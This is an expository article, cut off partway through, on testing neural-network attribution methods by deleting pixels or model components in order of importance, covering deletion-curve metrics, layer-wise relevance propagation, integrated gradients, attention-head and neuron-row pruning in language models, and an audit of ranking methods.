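# Testing attribution methods by removing model components in order of importance

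## Attribution scores and the deletion test on inputs

An attribution method gives each input feature or internal part of a neural network a score for its contribution to the network's output. A trained network often has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified a particular photograph as "horse". Attribution scores partly explain such an output. For an image, there is one score per pixel, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, with the high-scoring pixels in bright colours.

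*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. It treats the network as a function $F$ that turns an input of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of signal. For object recognition, the paper uses a black image as the baseline. A baseline is necessary because a contribution is only meaningful relative to an alternative, much as blaming a cause involves imagining the world without it.

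Engineers now use attribution scores to change models as well as to inspect them. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes work on language models that uses the scores to choose which parameters to prune, or which to alter so that a model refuses harmful requests. Wrong scores mislead people who read them in a heatmap, and when used for pruning they also lead engineers to remove the wrong parts of the model.

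### Why a plausible heatmap is not enough

Attribution scores are hard to check because there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Anyone can check an image classifier by comparing its labels with the photographs, but an expert could check an attribution this way only by already understanding how the network decides (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*). *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) calls this a paradox, since people want explanations because they don't know what the model is doing, and can't judge the explanations for the same reason.

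Judging a heatmap by whether it looks plausible is a poor substitute for testing it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses very accurately on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Its heatmaps for horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The classifier had learned to rely on that tag. Cutting it out greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse. A viewer who judged heatmaps by plausibility would have rejected the correct one and preferred one that highlighted the horse.

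Hand-drawn outlines of the object have the same weakness when used as an answer key. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) found that blank pixels beside a handwritten 3 could get high scores. Ink on the left would close the loops and make an 8. When they inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels, the network started to read the 3 as an 8.

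A map can also look right but have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. The maps from a popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same however much of the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Maps of the plain gradient passed the check. Integrated gradients, one of the two methods that recur below, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately.

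Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of tasks had confounded these experiments, so some of the failures may be artefacts of the tasks. Their reply weakens the verdict on particular methods but does little to support visual inspection, since they consider it an unsolved problem to evaluate methods by anything better than ad hoc visual inspection.

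### Two methods in outline

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts with the network's output score and passes it back down, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At each step a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ divides that relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input fed into it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

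Here $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. If two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron whose relevance is 3, they receive relevance 2 and 1. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The formula is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so LRP includes variant rules that add a small stabilising term or handle positive and negative contributions separately.

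Integrated gradients (IG) comes from Sundararajan and colleagues and repairs a defect of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output moves when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a network with one input has an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it alone produced the whole output. IG adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

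$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the IG scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

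Sundararajan et al. (2017) derived integrated gradients (IG) from axioms partly because no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of disturbing the data, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. They also argued that IG is the only method that satisfies their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that uniquely identify IG within a class of methods.

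An axiom that fixes the sum of the scores still allows a method to spread the correct total over the wrong pixels. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this about their own conservation rule, and construct a decomposition that obeys it but gives every feature the same sign, whatever the feature's actual role. There is therefore still a case for an experimental check, though it may be imperfect.

### Deleting features in order

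The deletion test assumes that if the attribution scores are right, destroying the high-scoring features should hurt the prediction, while destroying the low-scoring ones should have little effect. Bach and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white, so they could destroy a pixel by inverting it. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they inverted the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, and very slowly when they started with pixels whose attribution scores were near zero.

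A pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite value, so *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) generalised the procedure to any set of image regions and any way of erasing them.

1. Divide the image into regions and sort them by heatmap score, from highest to lowest. The result is an ordered list $\mathcal{O} = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L)$.
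2. Choose a removal function $g(x, r)$, which takes an image $x$ and a region $r$ and returns the image with the information in that region destroyed.
3. Apply $g$ again and again, each time to the already damaged image. Going down the list from the top is "most relevant first" (MoRF); going up from the bottom is "least relevant first" (LeRF). Both start from the intact image, $x^{(0)} = x$, and for $k = 1, \dots, L$:

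$$x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{MoRF}},\, r_k\big) \qquad\quad x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{LeRF}},\, r_{L+1-k}\big)$$

4. Feed every damaged image to the network, whose weights stay as they were, and record the score $f$ for the class in question.

Plotting $f$ against the share of regions removed gives a perturbation curve. With a good ranking the MoRF curve plunges early, and the LeRF curve stays high until near the end. Samek and colleagues define two summary numbers. The area over the MoRF perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the starting score, and the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two orders:

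$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big\rangle$$

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Larger values are better for both. If the experimenter stops early, $L$ in these two formulas is the number of steps taken.

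### A worked example, and why there are two orders

Suppose an input has four parts, A, B, C and D, which contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a score of 10. Suppose also that removing a part subtracts exactly its contribution, and that the attribution method has ranked the parts correctly.

| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, MoRF | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, LeRF | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

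The drops along the MoRF row are 0, 5, 8, 10 and 10. They sum to 33, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 6.6. The gaps between the rows are 0, 5, 6, 5 and 0. They sum to 16, and dividing by 5 gives an ABPC of 3.2.

An AOPC or ABPC score means little without reference values. In this example, random orders would average an AOPC of 5 and an ABPC of 0, and the exact reverse of the correct ranking would score 3.4 and −3.2. The highest AOPC that any ranking of these four parts can reach is 6.6, so a score well below 10 does not indicate a fault.

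If the method mistakenly ranks D above C at the bottom of the list, and the experimenter removes only two parts, the MoRF scores are still 10, 5, 2, so the mistake can't be detected from them. The LeRF scores become 10, 8, 8 instead of 10, 10, 8, which differs from the first removal. If the method instead swaps A and B at the top of the list, the MoRF scores become 10, 7, 2 and the LeRF scores don't change over the same two removals.

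Running both tests is useful because MoRF checks whether the top-ranked features matter and LeRF checks whether the bottom-ranked ones are dispensable. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) calls these two properties correctness and completeness. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the IG axiom of the same name.

This example is simpler than a real network because its contributions add up. When they do and the removal runs to the end, the LeRF curve is the MoRF curve flipped vertically and reversed left to right, and ABPC always equals twice the AOPC, minus the starting score. The second curve then adds no information. It becomes informative when the sweep stops early or when parts interact, as they do in real networks, where the two removal orders can rank different methods first.

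### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues used the deletion test to compare three ways of making heatmaps: sensitivity maps, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sensitivity maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel. Deconvolution sends the network's activations backwards through its layers to the image and discards negative evidence on the way. The baseline was a random ordering of regions.

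The experimenters took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which is mostly pictures of objects, and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. The regions were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. The removal function replaced every pixel in a square with a random colour drawn from a uniform distribution. They removed the top 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. In the terms of the example, this was a MoRF sweep that stopped early. They were interested in the highly relevant regions and said the order of the rest didn't matter for their purpose.

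LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that because the network was trained on MIT Places, the SUN397 images were somewhat unlike its training data and its gradients on them were unreliable. They add that a gradient indicates which small change would make an image more or less horse-like, for example, whereas the test measures which regions currently support the classification.

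This ranking of methods is now out of date, because the experiment predates IG and covered two image networks of the period. Several of the experimenters had also invented LRP. They argue that the test does not favour LRP because wiping out regions makes no use of its conservation rule, and they kept LRP's settings from earlier work. Both points seem fair, though an independent comparison would carry more weight. AOPC depends on the network as well as the heatmap. In a further experiment on small images, it rose as the network's performance improved during training, so it can only rank attribution methods applied to the same network.

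The paper uses LeRF and ABPC only in its appendix, to compare removal functions. Samek and colleagues kept the LRP heatmaps on SUN397 fixed and tried uniform noise, noise that matched the colour statistics of natural images, the average colour at each location, and blurring. Blurring and average colours left the MoRF curve fairly flat, which suggests that the network could still recognise the picture. The two kinds of noise gave much larger gaps between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A MoRF curve can therefore be flat because the removal failed, even when the ranking is good.

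A steep curve can also mislead. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues ran MoRF on two later image networks and filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings. With IG, the class score fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. In one picture of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the class score, yet the picture looked almost intact to a person. The reviewers conclude that IG had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that cause the network to make errors, by finding the pixels to which the network is oversensitive. LRP and a method that covers up patches of the image produced steadier declines. (Some of the reviewers also invented LRP, and the review describes their point of view as "slightly biased".) The network's output did depend on the pixels IG found, so whether this result counts against IG depends on what one wants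 from a score. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a broader concern in 2017, that class scores may fall simply because the network was not trained on such damaged images. This objection later led to tests that retrain the network after removing pixels.

The deletion test is still used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares image attribution methods by removing the most-attributed or the least-attributed regions step by step and tracking accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists AOPC among the common metrics for language models, where the features are pieces of text, but warns that such metrics can compare methods unfairly when their scores lead to the removal of different amounts of information. Eswar and colleagues use the same two orders but delete rows of a language model's weight matrices instead of image regions.

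## How the sweep is run on the parts inside a model

To apply the deletion test to a model's internal parts instead of pixels, an experimenter needs a list of parts to switch off. Most recent work uses transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The attention layer and the MLP each add their output to the token's vector, called the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

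### The procedure

1. Choose the type of component, such as neurons, neuron rows or attention heads, and the layers it may come from.
2. Run the intact model on a set of calibration examples and compute a score for every component on every example.
3. Average each component's scores over the examples.
4. Sort the components by average score, either in one list for the whole model or in a separate list for each layer.
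5. Make two copies of the model. In the LeRF copy, set the lowest-scoring $k\%$ of components to zero. In the MoRF copy, do the same to the highest-scoring $k\%$.
6. Measure both copies on examples that played no part in the calibration.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with a larger $k$ until the model has collapsed or the list runs out. Run the same sweep in random order for comparison.

If $B_k$ is the bottom $k\%$ of the list, $T_k$ the top $k\%$, and $\ell(M \setminus S)$ the average loss of model $M$ after the removal of a set $S$, the two curves are

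$$\text{LeRF}(k) = \ell(M \setminus B_k), \qquad \text{MoRF}(k) = \ell(M \setminus T_k)$$

Eswar and colleagues score neuron rows on 128 short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measure perplexity on 256 test passages. They remove from 0 to 90% of the rows in steps of 5 percentage points. Scoring takes less than 15 minutes per model on one A100 graphics processor, and the full set of sweeps takes three to nine hours because each point on each curve requires evaluating the model again with that share of rows removed.

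In the pixel test, each image has its own ranking. For model components, the experimenter averages scores over examples to get one ranking, then removes the same components for the whole test set. Averaging can give a low rank to a component that matters a lot on only a few examples. A component that scores 10 on one example in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below a component that scores 0.2 everywhere. The ranking therefore depends on the calibration data, and one computed from encyclopedia text may not reflect which components the model needs for arithmetic.

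Removing a component also changes the inputs to later components, whereas deleting a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged. For example, zeroing a component in block 3 changes the input to everything in block 4 and beyond. The scores usually come from a single pass over the intact model, so when 40% of the components are gone, the rest are still ranked by their scores in the intact model, even though their inputs have changed.

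Component sweeps also measure a different outcome. Samek and colleagues recorded the score for one class on each image, whereas component sweeps mostly record loss, perplexity or task accuracy over a dataset. Loss and perplexity rise as the model is damaged, so their curves go up instead of down like the pixel curves.

### Early sweeps on neurons and attention heads

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, erased neurons from both ends of a ranking. Their translation models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They set some of the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer to zero and then ran the decoder as usual. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top-ranked 10% (50 neurons) lowered BLEU, a score from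 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom-ranked 10% lowered it by 2 to 3 points. The pattern held for other language pairs.

Bau and colleagues ranked neurons without using attribution methods. In their simplest ranking, a neuron scored high if its activations correlated closely with those of some neuron in a separately trained model, on the hypothesis that different models learn the same important properties. The sweep can test a ranking from any source, so it can compare attribution methods with much cruder statistics. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and removing just five of them lowered the BLEU score by 15 points. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes similar checks on neuron rankings, by masking the neurons in a trained model and by leaving them out of training.

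Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran a LeRF sweep on attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a dial $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. A head's importance is the average size of the change in loss per small turn of its dial:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

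Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$ and $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. The right-hand side is the head's output multiplied by the gradient, so one forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score all the heads.

Michel and colleagues then removed the lowest-ranked heads first, a tenth of the total at a time. Performance did not drop noticeably until they had removed more than 20% of the heads from an English–French translation transformer, or more than 40% from BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, it dropped sharply.

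They had also removed heads one at a time, and comparing the two experiments shows how much components interact. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed BLEU significantly when removed alone, and half of those removals raised the score. The 96 single-head changes add up to a small gain, but removing 80% of these heads at once lowered BLEU from 36 to around 30.

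Ordering the heads by the damage caused by removing each one alone also gave a worse sweep than ordering them by $I_h$, even though the first score is a direct measurement and the second is an approximation. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports the same result. Pruning heads by an attribution score worked much better than pruning them by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone, and about as well as pruning them by a gradient score like $I_h$. Most of the single-head differences were probably too small to distinguish from noise.

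Training seems to produce the long stretch at the start of a LeRF curve where removing components does little harm. Michel and colleagues repeated the sweep throughout the training of a smaller translation model. In the first two epochs (passes over the training data), BLEU declined in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch onward, they could prune up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score.

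The work above removed the lowest-ranked heads, because the aim was to show that many heads are redundant. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) uses the same score but prunes the most important heads for each task, to find which heads the task depends on.

Some studies of neuron rankings measured the accuracy of a probe rather than the model's own performance. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the tense of a verb, from the network's activations, and these studies let it see only the top $k$ neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested two types of probe with three rankings, each forwards and reversed, plus a random order. They covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual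 version of BERT. In almost half, every forward ranking beat random order and random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its supposedly best ranking, so the accuracy reflected the probe as much as the ranking.

A probe also measures what information the activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov modified the top-ranked neurons and examined the model's own predictions. The neurons that mattered most to the model came from a simple ranking by the difference between average activations, which had not performed especially well with the probes. Step 6 of the procedure therefore measures the damaged model directly, without a second classifier.

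### What to count as one component

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 blocks, shows how much the choice of unit matters:

| Component | What its removal silences | Number in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | the whole output of one head | 1,024 |
| MLP hidden unit | one unit and everything it passes on | 458,752 |
| Neuron row | one output dimension of one weight matrix | 1,376,256 |
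| Connection | a single weight | about 7 billion |

Smaller components allow more precise cuts. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest part of a model that could still do one narrow task. They could generally remove more of the model by pruning individual weights than by pruning whole neurons and heads. However, current hardware gains little speed when scattered individual weights are set to zero, whereas BERT processed up to 17.5% more examples per second after Michel and colleagues removed half its heads entirely.

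The sweep could also remove sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Removing a feature means changing the activations while the model runs, whereas zeroing a row changes the stored weights and leaves an ordinary model file. Eswar and colleagues treat these as different classes of intervention and test only changes to the stored weights.

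The sweep also excludes the embedding and output matrices. Each row of these matrices corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, so zeroing a row would remove that token and leave the computation shared across tokens intact. Including these matrices would make the sweep partly measure how often the removed tokens occur in the test text.

### Why 30% of rows is not 30% of units

Most current language models have a gated MLP, with three weight matrices. The gate and up projections both read the token's vector $x$, and hidden unit $i$ is the product of their results:

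$$h_i = \text{act}(\text{gate}_i)\cdot \text{up}_i, \qquad \text{gate}_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \quad \text{up}_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

The down projection then turns the hidden units into an output, $y = W^{\text{down}} h$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

The usual activation function is SiLU, $\text{act}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0 at $z = 0$. If $\text{gate}_i = 2$ and $\text{up}_i = 3$, then $h_i$ is about $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$. Zeroing either the gate row or the up row makes one of the two factors 0, so $h_i$ is 0 for every input and removing the other row afterwards has no effect.

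A small MLP with ten hidden units has ten gate rows and ten up rows. Removing 30% of each disables three units if the removed gate and up rows belong to the same units, and six if they belong to different units. If the rows are chosen at random, a unit keeps working only if both its rows remain, which has probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so on average 51% of the units are disabled.

These differences are large in real models. In each block of Llama-3.1-8B, the gate and up projections have 14,336 rows each. The down projection and the attention layer's query and output projections have 4,096 each, and the key and value projections have 1,024 each. That makes 43,008 rows per block and 1,376,256 in the whole model, which matches the number Eswar and colleagues give. Two thirds of these are gate and up rows. If the lowest-ranked 30% of rows are all gate and up rows, removing them silences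 between 45% and 90% of the hidden units. The figure is 45% if both rows of a unit are always removed together, and 90% if they never are.

Some attribution methods make it likely that a unit's gate and up rows are removed together. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, trace a unit's contribution back along the gate path and the up path separately, and their linear approximation gives both paths the same score. A row ranking with such equal scores would remove both rows of a unit together. Removing 30% of the gate and up rows in this order would silence 30% of the units, compared with 51% for a random order, and the ranking would look better in a LeRF sweep for that reason alone. It would be sensible to report the number of silenced units alongside the number of removed rows, or to remove whole units, as Jantsch and colleagues do.

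Zeroing row $j$ of the down projection stops this one MLP from writing to coordinate $j$ of the residual stream, while other layers go on writing to and reading from that coordinate. Each of the block's 14,336 hidden units loses one of its 4,096 outgoing weights, but none is switched off. Eswar and colleagues found that down rows were heavily represented among the rows critical to general language modelling in this model. A single ranking of rows therefore mixes components whose removal has quite different effects, so removing the same percentage of rows from two rankings may not damage the computation equally.

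### Signs, averages and pooling

Many attribution scores are positive if the component pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Suppose component A scores +4 on one example and −4 on another, and component B scores +1 on both. A LeRF sweep removes A first if it ranks components by their signed averages, 0 and 1, but removes B first if it ranks them by the averages of their absolute values, 4 and 1. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because it stops scores of opposite sign from cancelling. Hatefi and colleagues average signed scores over the reference examples, so scores can cancel in their rankings.

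Either average can be justified. If the effects of removing components were additive, the signed average would correctly predict the average change in loss, since A helps as much as it hurts. The absolute average measures how much a component disturbs the model's behaviour in either direction, and it is the more cautious guide when many components are removed together. With a signed ranking, a LeRF sweep first removes the components that opposed the output, so the model may improve for a while. With an absolute ranking, it first removes the components that did very little.

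Whether components are ranked in one global list or in a separate list for each layer determines how the removals spread over the layers. Suppose the components in one layer score 40, 30, 20 and 10, and those in another score 4, 3, 2 and 1. Cutting the lowest half of a global list removes the entire second layer, whereas separate lists remove two components from each. The global list is right if the second layer is dispensable. But gradients often differ in scale between layers for reasons unrelated to importance, and then the global list can remove a layer just because its gradients are small. Michel and colleagues compromise by dividing each head's score by the $\ell_2$ norm of its layer's scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) before ranking all the heads together, which would give the two layers in the example identical scores.

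Removing the same share of every layer has its own drawback, because some layers tolerate removal better than others. Michel and colleagues could reduce most attention layers to a single head without a significant loss in performance. But when they did this to the last layer that connects the translation model's decoder to its encoder, BLEU fell by more than 13 points.

The best pooling may also depend on the score. Hatefi and colleagues tested Wanda, a pruning rule that multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input. Wanda did best when they ranked weights within each row, while LRP and plain gradients did better with one global list. Eswar and colleagues pool the rows of all layers for every ranking they test, including a row version of Wanda, so their sweep tests each score in combination with global pooling.

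### Pruning as a one-sided sweep

Anyone who shrinks a model by deleting its lowest-scoring parts is running a LeRF sweep, usually at a single value of $k$. Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights in each row of the linear layers of three Llama models, without any retraining. They used 128 passages of general web text for calibration, repeated this with three different samples, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

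| Ranking | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 7.98 | 5.48 | 6.13 |
| Weight size | 24.42 | 16.13 | 206.82 |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 6.94 | 9.86 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 7.14 | 9.82 |

Weight size alone is a poor guide, since a neuron with large weights may hardly ever be active. Wanda, which needs only a forward pass, does slightly better than LRP on the two smaller models. On Llama-3-8B, LRP gives lower perplexity, though the difference is within the error bars, while Wanda gives higher average accuracy on a range of tasks (57.1% against 55.2%). So the choice of outcome in step 6 can change which method comes out ahead. Hatefi and colleagues add that LRP improves with a larger calibration set and can then overtake Wanda. These results are for single weights ranked within each row and may not hold for whole rows ranked in one global list.

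The ranking of the methods changed when the task was narrow. Hatefi and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter model on the indirect-object task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to". They calibrated on sentences of this kind, pruned from the bottom of each method's list, and measured accuracy at each pruning rate, a procedure they adapted from the pixel test. With each method in its best pooling, LRP preserved performance on the task with the fewest weights, while plain gradients and neuron activations needed many more. One explanation is that Wanda scores how strongly a weight is used, regardless of the output, whereas LRP works backward from a particular output. This difference should matter little for general text and more for a single task.

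They also used the rankings to remove unwanted behaviour. For each component, they took its average score on general text and subtracted its average score on 93 prompts that had led the model to write highly toxic replies. They then removed the components with the lowest difference, which matter for toxic text and little else. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, clearly reduced the average toxicity of the replies and left perplexity on WikiText-2 unchanged, though the effect on toxicity varied from prompt to prompt.

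Pruning experiments skip the most-relevant-first (MoRF) half of the test, so they can't detect errors in the order of the parts that stay in the model.

### Ablating and restoring the top-ranked components

Jantsch and colleagues score every attention head and MLP hidden unit with Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), which takes the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct next token and passes it backwards through the model. This requires one forward and one backward pass. In the disruption test, they zero more and more of the top-ranked components and track the probability of the correct token. In the recovery test, they start with the components zeroed and restore them in order, highest-ranked first. Keeping only the top $k\%$ is the same as removing the bottom $(100-k)\%$, so a recovery curve is a LeRF curve read from right to left.

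The summary score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve. Among the rival rankings, Attn-only orders heads by activation size, and MLP-only does the same for hidden units. AtP (attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting a component. In each cell below, the first number is for completing factual statements and the second is for the indirect-object task.

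| Model | Random | MLP-only | Attn-only | AtP | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 / 5.7 | 27.2 / 26.7 | 92.8 / 92.9 | 81.4 / 84.4 | 123.5 / 86.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.8 / 3.6 | 27.4 / 22.0 | 90.2 / 90.9 | 120.8 / 76.3 | 136.5 / 127.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 / 4.9 | 28.7 / 27.6 | 72.0 / 82.5 | 42.0 / 32.3 | 104.4 / 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.0 / 3.2 | 47.2 / 27.6 | 70.0 / 76.4 | 51.7 / 54.1 | 187.6 / 126.9 |
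| Mistral-7B | 4.5 / 2.3 | 27.5 / 24.8 | 90.8 / 94.4 | 107.7 / 104.5 | 143.8 / 172.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 6.9 / 5.8 | 27.7 / 27.5 | 60.4 / 75.3 | 230.7 / 142.0 | 191.1 / 112.3 |

LTP has the highest score in eight of the twelve comparisons and AtP in two, both on GPT-2 Large, an older model without a gated MLP. The two rankings based on simple activation statistics have mixed results. Attn-only has the highest score in the remaining two comparisons and beats AtP in seven of the twelve, even though it uses no information about the output it is supposed to explain. MLP-only scores poorly in every comparison.

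Jantsch and colleagues say that Attn-only ranks heads and MLP-only ranks hidden units, but they don't say what happens to the components each method leaves unranked. This may complicate the comparison. If the MLPs stay on while Attn-only restores the heads, its task is much easier than that of a method that must restore both.

The disruption test hardly separates the methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, every ranking except the random one brings the area under the disruption curve below 1, because removing a few highly active or highly scored components is enough to break the model. The methods differ almost entirely in recovery, where MLP-only does no better than random order. Both score 27.5 on the indirect-object task. A ranking can therefore find components the model needs and still be no better than random order at finding a set that is enough to perform the task.

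Several totals exceed 100 because, over much of the curve, the partly restored model gave the correct token a higher probability than the intact model does. This happens because the scores are signed, so LTP restores the components that support the token before those that oppose it. On the indirect-object task with Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rises above 140% of its normal value, then declines as the opposing components return. This overshoot raises a method's total, though a model that gives the token a higher probability than the original does is arguably no more faithful to it.

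Weighting the gate and up paths differently inside LTP would have raised its total on this task from 87.7 to 153.4, well above that of Attn-only. Jantsch and colleagues kept equal weights as the default for all tasks, which seems right, since choosing the weights by their score would fit the method to the test.

They also compared LTP's scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with the effect of overwriting each head's output, using 200 indirect-object sentences. Among the heads with a real effect, the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.905). Across all the heads, the correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. That noise is harmless in a LeRF sweep as long as those 900 heads stay at the bottom of the ranking.

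## An audit of seven ranking methods in five language models

In a July 2026 preprint, Eswar and colleagues at Lexsi Labs ran the row sweep in both directions on five language models and compared seven selectors on each. They wanted to know whether attribution methods find dispensable rows better than statistics that take little compute, and whether a ranking that hardly changes between calibration sets is therefore a good one.

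### The selectors and the measurements

The researchers zeroed each set of rows in the trained model and measured the result without any retraining or repair. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and three Llama models: the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 and the 8B version of Llama 3.1. By their count, the five models have between 377,000 and 3.5 million rows.

| Selector | Score of row $i$ | What it needs |
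|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number (results averaged over three seeds) | nothing |
| Magnitude | average of $\lvert W_{ij} \rvert$ over the row | the weights |
| Wanda, row version | $\sum_j \lvert W_{ij} \rvert \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(x_j)$ | forward passes |
| MeanActivation | average size of the row's output | forward passes |
| LRP | relevance passed back from the next-token loss | one backward pass per example |
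| IG | gradients at 16 steps from a zero baseline | sixteen backward passes per example |
| Rank average | mean of the row's LRP and IG ranks | both of the above |

$\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)$ is the root mean square of input $j$ over the calibration text. MeanActivation and the row version of Wanda can disagree. For example, if a row has weights +1 and −1 on two inputs that both always equal 2, its output is always 0, so its MeanActivation score is 0 but its Wanda score is 4. Neither score measures whether later layers use the output. The rank average, which the paper calls Consensus-2, is based on the idea that LRP and IG make different mistakes, so a row that both rate as unimportant is safer to remove.

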